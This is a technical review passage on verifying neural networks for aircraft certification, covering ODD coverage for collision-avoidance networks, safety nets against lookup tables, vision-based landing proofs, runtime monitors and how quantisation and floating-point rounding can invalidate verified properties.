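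In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a count manageable. Their example is VerticalCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. They divided its five parameters into bands: 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until closest approach and 9 for the previous advisory. That gives 55,296,000 combinations.

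They first assumed that the intruder flies level and left out the previous advisory, which reduced the number of combinations to 192,000. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft cannot meet in time. For example, with ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb at most 533 feet, so it cannot reach an intruder 1,000 feet above. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations. Nearly two million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

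Stefani and colleagues write that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful. If the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, a network that wrongly advises a climb can make a harmless encounter dangerous. Leaving out the previous advisory is also risky. VerticalCAS uses a different network for each of the nine previous advisories, so a combination counts as covered after a single simulation that used only one of the nine networks.

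The method is still more precise than the check in the ForMuLA report, where EASA and Collins divided the ODD into subspaces and checked whether each contained enough examples. Stefani and colleagues object that the report's demonstration combined only mission pattern with operating environment, relied on visual inspection and did not specify the size of the subspaces. They also stress that covering a combination shows only that someone has tested it, not that the model behaves correctly there. A proof for each combination would show correct behavior, if a verifier can produce one.

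### Why images are harder

For VerticalCAS, each combination of bands is a box of input values that an engineer can give directly to a verifier. For the runway finder, "three kilometres away in light fog" describes the scene, but the network receives 262,144 pixels, so the verifier needs the set of all images that fit the description.

Enlarging the ball around a stored image doesn't produce that set. Fog blends its own brightness into each pixel. If the fog has brightness 220 and lets half the light through, a tarmac pixel of 60 becomes 140 and a white marking of 200 becomes 210. The largest change is 80 grey levels, so a ball that includes the foggy image needs a radius of at least 80 in the maximum norm. If all the original pixels lie between 60 and 200, that ball also contains a uniform grey picture of brightness 130, which differs from the original by at most 70 at any pixel. Two such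 photographs with the runway in different places would both have this grey picture in their balls. A network that kept its runway corners within three pixels throughout each ball would therefore have to return nearly the same corners for both photographs.

Glare can turn a dark patch white without changing the rest of the image. A small camera movement has a similarly large effect on single pixels. If the picture is 512 pixels wide and spans 40 degrees, a turn of a tenth of a degree shifts everything by about 1.3 pixels, and a pixel at the edge of a marking can change by 140 levels. In all three cases, the scene changes in a simple way, but many pixels change together by large amounts.

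### Collision avoidance

The best-known success with low-dimensional inputs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to succeed the TCAS II equipment on today's airliners. The logic of ACAS Xu is a table with a score for every possible advisory in every encounter. Even after developers cut the horizontal part by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained networks to approximate the table.

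The research version has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time intervals and five previous advisories (*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, 2021). Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft (*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2021). Six layers of 50 units turn these into scores for five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side.

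#### Proving selected properties

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, an early exact verifier. They wrote ten properties, each restricting the advisory in a region of inputs. For instance, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) records that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2023 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks.

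These proofs cover whole regions of encounters, so they go beyond the local evaluations that EASA had in mind. But the ten properties don't specify the right advisory for every encounter, and the competition checks six of them on only one network each. Such partial checks can still find serious faults. Cofer reported that the verifier Marabou found a collision-avoidance network that did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

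A single good advisory also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed whole encounters. They used verifiers to bound the advisories a network could give, then calculated every way the encounter could develop. For networks inspired by ACAS X, they proved that either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres would keep the aircraft safe, as long as both aircraft moved within assumed limits. With looser limits, some encounters could become unsafe.

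The result did not carry over to the earlier ACAS Xu networks. The title of a 2022 paper cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) says that the neural compression of the early ACAS Xu prototype "is unsafe". The paper's method works backwards from collisions to the encounters that lead to them. Years of proofs about selected properties had not ruled out such collisions.

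#### Checking against the table

Damour and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes in detail. They compared the network with the original table, in these steps:

1. They split the inputs into 304,000 boxes along the grid lines of the table.
2. For each box, a fast abstract-interpretation tool calculated which advisories the network could give, and they checked that these were consistent with the table.
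3. Where the fast tool could not decide, they used exact solvers, including Reluplex.
4. They stored the table's entries for every box that remained unconfirmed. This store is the "safety net".
5. In flight, the software looks in the safety net first and runs the network only if the encounter is not there.

The combined system agrees with the table everywhere in the domain they studied, however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network only makes the safety net larger. Their networks agreed with the table in about 95% to 96% of cases, and the safety nets took up less than 200 kilobytes. But they fixed both speeds and considered only one value of the time to conflict, so only three inputs varied.

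The German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose researchers wrote *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, has since built safety nets for open-source horizontal and vertical systems. It ran the networks at every grid point of the tables and stored each wrong answer. The 40 horizontal networks covered about 2.2 million points and were right at 99.65% of them on average. The 9 vertical networks covered about 36 million points and were right at 97.77% on average. With the corrections, the horizontal system needs 4.8 megabytes and the vertical system needs 223, so both fit in current avionics.

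This guarantee is exhaustive, but it applies only to the grid points. In flight, the software rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. An earlier paper, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), proposed the same kind of rounding so that a verifier could try every input. Because the network receives only grid points as input, the check covers everything the network can do. It does not show whether the advisory for a grid point suits an aircraft some distance from it. At long range, the horizontal system's grid points lie 8,000 feet and nine degrees apart. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the new system can give different advice from the tables there, even though the two match at every grid point.

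If the table switches from "weak left" to "weak right" between two neighbouring points, a little sensor noise can reverse the advice, and a perfect copy of the table has the same instability. DLR's researchers therefore go too far when they count LM-12 among the objectives that their check addresses as a by-product. Agreement with the table is much better evidence for LM-10, where the applicant verifies the model against its requirements.

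The systems are also simplified. The horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. DLR's researchers estimate that the full specification would require about 1.2 billion grid points for each horizontal network, over 20,000 times as many as now. The vertical networks would need about 32 times as many.

### Distances that must not be too short

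Some functions must be estimated accurately, but with no errors in the dangerous direction. For example, a crew can tolerate an estimate of the aircraft's braking distance that is 50 metres too long, but might run off the runway if it is 50 metres too short. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021), co-written by Airbus researchers, describes a way to train a network to approximate a known function, with a guarantee that the network's output lies above the function over the entire domain. The paper lists the braking distance of an autonomous vehicle among its applications.

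A finite number of checks can cover a continuous domain if both the true distance *h* and the network *f* never decrease when an input rises. Engineers can divide the domain into boxes. In each box, let *a* be the corner where every input is lowest and *b* the corner where every input is highest. If *f*(*a*) ≥ *h*(*b*), then for every *x* in the box

*f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*a*) ≥ *h*(*b*) ≥ *h*(*x*).

One comparison therefore checks infinitely many inputs. For a distance that grows by 20 metres per tonne between 50 and 70 tonnes, boxes half a tonne wide require 40 comparisons. This reduces accuracy, because the network has to overestimate the distance by at least ten metres at the lower end of each box. Narrower boxes reduce this margin but require more comparisons, and ten inputs with 40 steps each would produce about 10¹⁶ boxes.

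The applicant also has to justify the two assumptions. Developers can make a network monotone by design, for instance by using only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Whether the true distance is monotone depends on physics. Heavier and faster aircraft need more distance, but temperature affects both the air and the brakes, so its overall effect is less obvious.

The guarantee is relative to the known function, so if that function underestimates the distance on a wet runway, the network may do so too. The same training method can produce a second network that always lies below the function, so that the two networks enclose the function's value for every input. This is a global limit on error, which EASA's stability formula does not provide.

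### Vision-based landing

Proofs for camera images cover much less. Kouvaros and colleagues verified networks that detect keypoints, such as runway corners, to estimate an aircraft's position. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a runway image dataset for research, describes their work as providing robustness guarantees for the perception stage of an autonomous landing system. It also says that work on vision-based landing typically uses proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describes its ODD in detail. Without that description, nobody can work out what share of the ODD a set of proofs covers.

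*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns realistic changes of view, described by homographies, the geometric transformations that relate two camera views of a flat surface such as a runway. A homography can represent a slight turn or movement of the camera, which resembles what happens on an approach much more closely than independent changes to each pixel do.

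To keep the verification feasible, the researchers reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Reducing the runway finder's 512 by 512 images to that size would merge each block of 256 pixels into one and shrink the three-pixel limit on a corner's movement to less than a fifth of a pixel. The researchers also changed the task from locating the runway to deciding whether there is one. An image counted as containing a runway if the runway filled more than 25 pixels, and as empty if it filled less than one. They left out the images in between to separate the two classes more clearly. Those images matter a great deal for certification, because a distant runway looks small and grows gradually during the approach.

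The researchers then drew their verification cases from images that the network already classified correctly. Each case therefore covers only the region around one image, although that region has a more meaningful shape. The competition results in section 7 showed that verifiers can now prove properties of a much larger image classifier when the pixels change slightly. This study used small images, which suggests that realistic changes are still considerably harder to verify.

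For keypoint detectors, *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) uses joint specifications, which place conditions on several keypoints together. A separate limit on each keypoint can be too strict or too loose for the task. In landing, for example, if all four runway corners shift three pixels to the left, the aircraft's estimated heading changes slightly. If two shift left and two shift right, the runway seems to have a different width, which can change the estimated distance. A joint specification can distinguish between these cases.

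*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) starts from the view that formal analysis cannot be applied directly to a learned network, and that assurance therefore often reduces to tests on held-out data. This is a fair description for a whole ODD, but it overstates the problem in general, since Kouvaros and others have produced local proofs.

### What MLEAP tried

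The MLEAP consortium finished its work in May 2024. EASA's *MLEAP Final report* gives a target for each of its three use cases:

- The speech recogniser had to transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions with at most 10% of words wrong, whatever the noise, speaking rate or accent.
- The inspection system had to detect lightning strikes and dents on aircraft with 95% accuracy.
- The ACAS Xu model had to reproduce the lookup tables completely.

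Only the last target covers an entire domain, because someone had already recorded the right answer for every grid point. The consortium itself questioned what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. For example, an inspection system could reach 95% and still miss every dent near a door.

The consortium compared statistical, formal and empirical methods, the three groups used in ISO/IEC 24029. The table gives the consortium's initial assessment of what each group is suitable for.

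| Property or criterion | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-algorithm stability | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable, since the algorithm is probably too large |
| Stability of trained and inference models | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistics |
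| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scalability | Requires people | Through sampling | Locally |

The consortium found that most robustness and stability properties that current methods can verify are local, unless there are few enough inputs for global verification. It thought validation could still be meaningful if the applicant defines the properties well. It recommended combining methods to cover as much of the input space as possible with reasonable effort. After experiments on the three use cases and on examples from space, cars and healthcare, it concluded that EASA's stability and robustness requirements are workable.

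The consortium obtained precise bounds on the generalisation gap between development and operation for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in ACAS Xu did not clearly improve generalisation. Methods for judging whether data are complete were useful for tables and images but not for speech, and none was sufficient alone.

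MLEAP therefore supports using local proofs but does not specify how many an applicant needs. It expresses the consortium's opinion, so it does not commit EASA. An applicant can cite the report as a reason for choosing a combination of methods, but still has to agree with EASA on what the combination must show.

### Ways to close the gap

#### Splitting the domain

For a network with a few numerical inputs, an applicant can divide the whole domain into boxes and prove the property in each. If the domain later grows, the old proofs remain valid as long as the network stays the same, so the applicant only has to prove the property in the new boxes.

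The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which limits this approach to small problems. If a box crosses the border between two correct answers, the property has to allow both, so a network could give the wrong one at a particular point without violating it. Smaller boxes shrink the affected region but never remove it. For images, splitting the ODD organises the evidence but doesn't by itself give the verifier a property to prove.

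#### Combining proofs with statistics

An applicant can instead prove stability around randomly chosen inputs and estimate how often stability fails elsewhere, as with the bearing-life estimator. Like a generalisation bound, a low overall failure rate can hide frequent failures in a rare condition such as low sun.

Sampling images within each pair of ODD ranges would help. If stability holds around 299 independent images from one pair, the applicant can state with 95% confidence that it fails for fewer than 1% of images in that pair. Sampling 1,125 pairs separately would take 336,375 proofs, but each image belongs to 45 pairs, so in the best case about 7,500 images would be enough. This would extend EASA's pairwise criterion from performance to stability with a manageable number of proofs. However, the 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, and a failure that needs three conditions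 together could still be missed. Covering all ten-way combinations to the same standard would take almost three billion proofs.

Proofs can also bound probabilities over a whole encounter. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision when a network chooses the advisories. The MLEAP report describes the general method, which divides the possible states into cells and calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous state from each. The calculated probabilities were slightly higher for the network than for the table it replaced. Unlike an estimate from simulations, the limit is guaranteed, but only if aircraft move as the model assumes. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, real intruders turn more sharply than the model allows.

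Conformal prediction requires no proofs about the network. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to detectors that draw a box around the runway. In the basic method, engineers use a separate set of images to measure how much each predicted box must grow to contain the true runway. With 999 such images, they take the 990th smallest amount and enlarge every future box by that much. A new box then contains the runway with a probability of at least 99%, however large or complex the network is. This guarantee depends on new images resembling the old ones, and the 99% is again an average over all conditions. The method also limits errors without showing that the output is stable.

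#### Verifying physical parameters

Many realistic changes depend on only a few quantities. In the fog example, every pixel equals *t* times its clear-weather brightness plus (1 − *t*) times 220, where *t* is the share of light that gets through. Engineers can add this calculation as an extra layer in front of the network. The verifier then has a single input, *t*, and can check every fog density from *t* = 0.5 to *t* = 1 for that photograph. The blank grey picture is no longer in the set, because no value of *t* in this range produces it.

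The same idea works for the aircraft's position if a geometric model can calculate what the camera would see from each position. In principle, a proof could then cover a range of positions instead of individual photographs, which is much closer to what LM-12 requires. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) belongs to this line of research.

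Such a proof depends on how accurately the scene is modelled. Real fog is thicker in some places than others and hides distant objects more than near ones. A geometric model may include the runway's edges and markings but leave out tyre marks, shadows and parked aircraft. An applicant would have to show through measurements that real images stay close enough to the modelled ones, and the property would have to allow for the remaining difference. Modelling the scene is probably still the most promising approach for images, because engineers can compare a fog model with real photographs but cannot check a ball of arbitrary pixel changes against the weather.

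#### Monitors and fallbacks

If an applicant cannot prove that a network is stable everywhere, the system can monitor for unreliable inputs or outputs and switch to a fallback. A safety net does this for collision avoidance, with the table as the fallback. It works because the software can check whether an encounter is on the list of known errors. No such list exists for camera images, and a monitor that accepted only images within two grey levels of one for which stability had been proved would reject almost every image.

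Landing monitors therefore check whether the output makes sense. *LARD 2.0* describes a real-time system that estimates its own uncertainty and borrows a technique from satellite navigation, where receivers compare redundant signals to detect a faulty one. Runway corners are redundant in a similar way. If the runway's dimensions are known, the four corners provide eight coordinates to determine only six unknowns, the camera's position and orientation. If no camera position and orientation fits all four corners, at least one corner must be wrong.

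Consistent errors can pass this test. If the network places every corner 40 pixels too far left in the 40-degree view used earlier, the result looks almost the same as if the aircraft had turned by about three degrees. A comparison with the heading sensor would catch this error, provided the network and the sensor fail independently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes also examining the features the network calculates between input and output. The researchers concede that no one can yet fully explain a deep network's decisions.

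False alarms also limit how strict a monitor can be. At 30 images per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand would interrupt the guidance about every half minute. Designers can require several rejections in a row, but the system then takes longer to react to a real fault.

The fallback also has to be available at that moment. A pilot who can see the runway may be able to take over or go around, but in fog or close to the ground there may be little time to do either. In the Level 3 operations that EASA covers in Proposed Issue 03, there may be no pilot to take over. A monitor also cannot replace the evidence for LM-12, which concerns the trained model itself.

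## Does a verified property survive on the aircraft's computer?

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic. The aircraft runs a program that engineers converted from the trained model, on a processor that keeps only a limited number of digits. The two functions are usually close but rarely identical. A runway finder proven to move no corner by more than three pixels before conversion might therefore move one by 3.1 pixels afterwards.

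### What changes during conversion

As EASA describes it, converting the model to another file format means removing the parts that only training needs, turning the weights into constants and saving the result in a form the target computer can use. This should be harmless, but it can introduce errors if two programs implement the same operation differently. For example, if they pad an image on opposite sides before filtering it, every detected corner may shift by a pixel.

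Other steps change the numbers themselves. Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little, and quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. If 8 bits provide 127 steps between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 53/127, or about 0.4173. That error is small, but a network can have millions of weights, so the errors can add up.

The order of the arithmetic also matters, because a computer rounds after every addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like this to show that a property correctly proved for the ideal network can be false for the installed one. The paper also points out that processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same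 image can produce different outputs.

This is one reason graphics processors are difficult to approve. EASA writes that existing hardware guidance doesn't account for their peculiarities, such as non-deterministic pipelining, and that graphics processors will need their own guidance. In their slides on the ED-324 draft, SAE International and EUROCAE treat graphics processors as "random hardware", which probably means that the applicant uses failure rates to account for their breakdowns. A failure rate would not account for a change in the order of addition, which can happen on a processor that is working correctly.

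### How EASA wants applicants to carry a property over

For the runway finder, the objectives in Issue 02 lead to roughly these steps:

1. The applicant records a description of the trained model (LM-15) and later validates it (IMP-02).
2. The applicant sets tolerances for the difference between the two models' outputs (IMP-01), for instance a tenth of a pixel for each coordinate.
3. The applicant lists every conversion and optimisation, with the tools and hardware that perform it, and validates its effect on the model (IMP-04).
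4. The applicant names the properties that must survive, such as the three-pixel stability limit, and verifies that no transformation has adversely altered them (IMP-06).
5. The applicant identifies differences between the computers and software involved, such as mathematical libraries, and assesses their possible effects (IMP-07).

Naming the properties is essential because a conversion can preserve one and damage another. For example, average accuracy on the test set may stay the same while the worst-case movement of a corner increases. If the applicant lists only accuracy, IMP-06 does not require anyone to check for that increase.

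During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that don't affect the model's behaviour or performance. Others go back to the learning stage, where the applicant assesses them under LM-06 and verifies the optimised model. It is unclear where quantisation belongs. EASA gives it as an example under LM-06, but also lists the choice of a fixed-point format, which rounds numbers in much the same way, among the optimisations allowed during implementation. The route presumably depends on the tolerances from IMP-01. If so, an applicant with a generous tolerance could treat coarse quantisation as having no effect, and EASA gives no rule for choosing the tolerance.

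IMP-07 compares the platform used for training with the one used to verify the inference model. Read literally, it leaves out the aircraft's computer if engineers verify the inference model on a desktop computer. Under IMP-11 the applicant does test the constituent on that aircraft computer, but those tests check the constituent's requirements only at selected inputs. An applicant who verifies the model on a desktop computer should therefore compare all three platforms.

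IMP-07 does not apply when the applicant verifies all of the model's properties by running the inference model on the target platform. This is simple for accuracy, because engineers can run the whole test set on the aircraft's computer. It is harder for stability, because tests on the target only sample the images in a set, and a formal verifier runs on a workstation. DLR's horizontal collision-avoidance system is an exception, because engineers could run its networks on the target at every grid point. For a network that takes images as input, the applicant should expect IMP-07 to apply.

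Keeping the evidence about the trained model separate from the evidence about the conversion can save work when the hardware changes. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and operators may have to replace a processor that nobody makes any more. When only the inference platform changes, EASA expects no change to the LM objectives but applies IMP-01 to IMP-07 again. A stability proof for the trained model would then remain valid, and the applicant would only have to show that the newly converted model stays close enough to the trained one. If the applicant had proved stability only for the installed version, it would have to repeat the proof.

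### Why the tolerance counts twice

Write *f* for the trained model and *g* for the inference model. Suppose a proof shows that *f* changes by less than ε between two inputs *x* and *x*′, and that *f* and *g* differ by at most τ on every input in the set. By the triangle inequality,

‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ ‖*g*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*′)‖ + ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ + ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ < τ + ε + τ.

The inference model's output therefore changes by less than ε + 2τ. The tolerance counts twice because conversion can shift the two outputs in opposite directions. Suppose noise moves a corner in the trained model from 100.24 to 102.76 pixels. If the inference model rounds its output to the nearest half pixel, the corner moves from 100 to 103. Rounding shifts the two positions by 0.24 pixels each in opposite directions, so the movement grows from 2.52 to 3 pixels.

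If the requirement is a movement of less than three pixels and the proof gives a limit of 2.6, the margin is 0.4 pixels, which allows a τ of 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the guaranteed limit is 2.8 pixels. With τ = 0.25, it is 3.1, so the proof no longer shows that the requirement is met, although the inference model may still meet it. A proof that gives a limit of exactly three pixels leaves no margin for conversion error.

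The loss is smaller if the applicant shows directly that the system meets the safety need. The guidance function tolerates an error of five pixels, and the trained model is within two pixels of the truth on the undisturbed image. On a noisy image, the inference model's error is then less than 2 + 2.6 + 0.25 = 4.85 pixels. This sum includes τ only once because it doesn't use the inference model's output on the undisturbed image. The applicant could therefore show that the installed system is accurate enough, even though it can't prove the three-pixel limit.

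### Why test data cannot supply the tolerance

τ must be at least as large as the difference between the two models on every image in the set that the proof covers, because *x*′ can be any of those images. The largest difference found by running both models on the test set may be far below the largest difference over that whole set.

Suppose conversion changes each pixel's influence on one corner coordinate by a millionth of a pixel per grey level, randomly up or down. On an ordinary image these 262,144 errors mostly cancel, leaving a difference of about 0.07 pixels. Testers who never saw a difference above 0.15 pixels would calculate a limit of 2.6 + 0.3 = 2.9 pixels and conclude that the requirement holds.

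The proof, however, allows every pixel to change by two grey levels in whichever direction does the most harm. The errors then add another 0.52 pixels of movement, and the total could reach 3.12 pixels. Camera noise will practically never form that pattern, but an applicant who relies on its being so unlikely no longer has a proof for every image in the set. Only one of Cima and colleagues' two closeness conditions, the one for all inputs, can supply τ here.

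A valid τ needs an analysis of both models over the whole set of inputs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, mentions differential verification, which bounds the difference between a network and its pruned or quantised version over a region of inputs. Existing methods assume that both versions run in exact arithmetic, so the applicant would have to add a separate limit for rounding error. When the proof concerns one stored image, engineers can measure the difference at that image by running both models on it, so only the τ for the disturbed image has to be proved.

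### Rounding errors can defeat a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this problem is real. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, and used MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Their attack had three steps:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier would only just confirm that no permitted change could alter its class.
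2. They had the verifier find the permitted image on which the correct class had the smallest lead.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image, within the permitted limits, until rounding errors tipped the answer to another class.

They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that contradicted the verifier's result. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which speeds up image filters by using fewer multiplications, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four implementations. EASA lists Winograd among the optimisations allowed during implementation, so an applicant should not assume that it is harmless just because the formulas are mathematically equivalent.

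The attack needs images that are almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier can prove, and ordinary images usually have more margin. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images, so it gave no false proof there. Jia and Rinard did get a false proof from it using a network designed for the purpose. They also reject the quick fix of proving a property for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, because nothing shows that such a margin is large enough. The ε + 2τ calculation avoids this objection only if the applicant has proved τ.

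Murray found a similar pattern with a certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally verified. On ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, false certificates appeared only for input changes of about two millionths or less. A search of real test images found none at the sizes of change normally used for these networks. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The additions cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding the large sums loses digits of the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of the 9,549 certified images had false certificates.

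For a network that the applicant trains itself and runs with 32-bit numbers, quantisation and pruning are therefore likely to matter much more than rounding. The risk from rounding is greater when someone else supplies the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic and misbehave only when they detect a particular precision or order of addition. All the verifiers they tested missed this. Such a network would also pass tests on a desktop computer that didn't use that precision or order, which is a strong reason to repeat the tests on the aircraft's hardware.

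### How verifiers have responded

Most leading verification tools still assume exact arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, nnenum and CORA among the tools that do, so their proofs about the bearing-life estimator apply to an idealised version without rounding. Certificates written in exact fractions remove rounding from the proof check, but the network on the aircraft still rounds its calculations.

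Murray's own method resembles the ε + 2τ argument. It keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the outputs, over all permitted inputs. It also checks that no calculation overflows. For 32-bit digit classifiers, accounting for rounding lowered the share of images with a certificate only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For a network that classifies small photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%, and using measurements from a more precise run raised it to 33%. The method certified nothing with 16-bit floating-point numbers. ERAN, an older tool that can account for rounding, proved almost nothing on four of five networks in its standard 32-bit mode.

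Another approach is to verify the program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 problems about neural network code in C. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly, 3% incorrectly and the rest not at all, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, about the size of the bearing estimators. These tools are not ready to supply certification evidence for whole networks.

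The same work gives a simple example of rounding breaking a property. The function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function, always rises with *x*. But in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003. A monotonicity requirement therefore needs a small margin for rounding.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids much of the difficulty. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, and the helicopter engineers have shown how to prove that nothing does. Jia and Rinard recommend quantising the calculation so that the verifier and the installed network agree exactly. An applicant could quantise the model under LM-06, prove stability for the quantised version and run the same integers on the aircraft. Quantising after the proof is a large source of error, but quantising first can nearly eliminate the difference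 between the proved network and the installed one. However, when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied the verification of quantised networks much less than that of unquantised ones.

### Giving a model one exact meaning

All these comparisons require agreement on what the trained model calculates. Companies often exchange models in ONNX, a common file format that lists a network's operations and weights. Manino and colleagues note that an ONNX file doesn't contain enough detail to verify an implementation. It may specify that two matrices must be multiplied, for example, but not the order in which the computer adds the products. Two teams could therefore follow the same file correctly and build programs with different outputs.

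EASA requires a model description under LM-15 but doesn't say how precise it has to be. The ED-324 draft also uses a model description to hand the model over from training to implementation, and distinguishes exact from approximate replication. The committee's public slides don't define these terms, so this section uses their ordinary engineering meaning.

In exact replication, the program on the aircraft gives the same output as the description for every input, down to the last bit. The description must therefore specify the number formats, the rounding and the order of additions in every sum. Programmers can treat it as low-level requirements and trace each line of code to it, which restores the chain from requirements to code that DO-178C relies on. With exact replication, τ is zero, provided the proof used the arithmetic in the description. If the proof used exact arithmetic instead,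 the rounding gap remains, but it is between the proof and the description.

Approximate replication allows a stated difference τ, so engineers can use faster algorithms or a different processor, but the applicant has to justify τ. The tolerances in IMP-01 suggest that EASA expects at least some applicants to choose it. Exact replication seems better for a small network with a stability proof, because speed matters less and the proof applies unchanged. For a large image network, forcing every sum into a fixed order may make the program too slow for the aircraft's computer.

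A working group called SONNX is preparing a profile of ONNX for safety-related systems, which is a version that adds precise rules to the general format. In the 2026 conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn described the limits of ONNX for certification, the need for exact syntax and meaning, and the group's initial results. Critical Software, a company in the group, had two related papers accepted at research conferences that year. Its work covers formal definitions of individual operations and of the graphs that connect them, with proofs that a computer can check.

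The profile and ED-324 were both still in development in 2026. If ED-324 comes out first, applicants may have to write a model description without an agreed language for it. Until the profile is ready, an applicant can add the missing details to an ONNX file, starting with the number formats and the order of additions, and agree with EASA on whether replication has to be exact.
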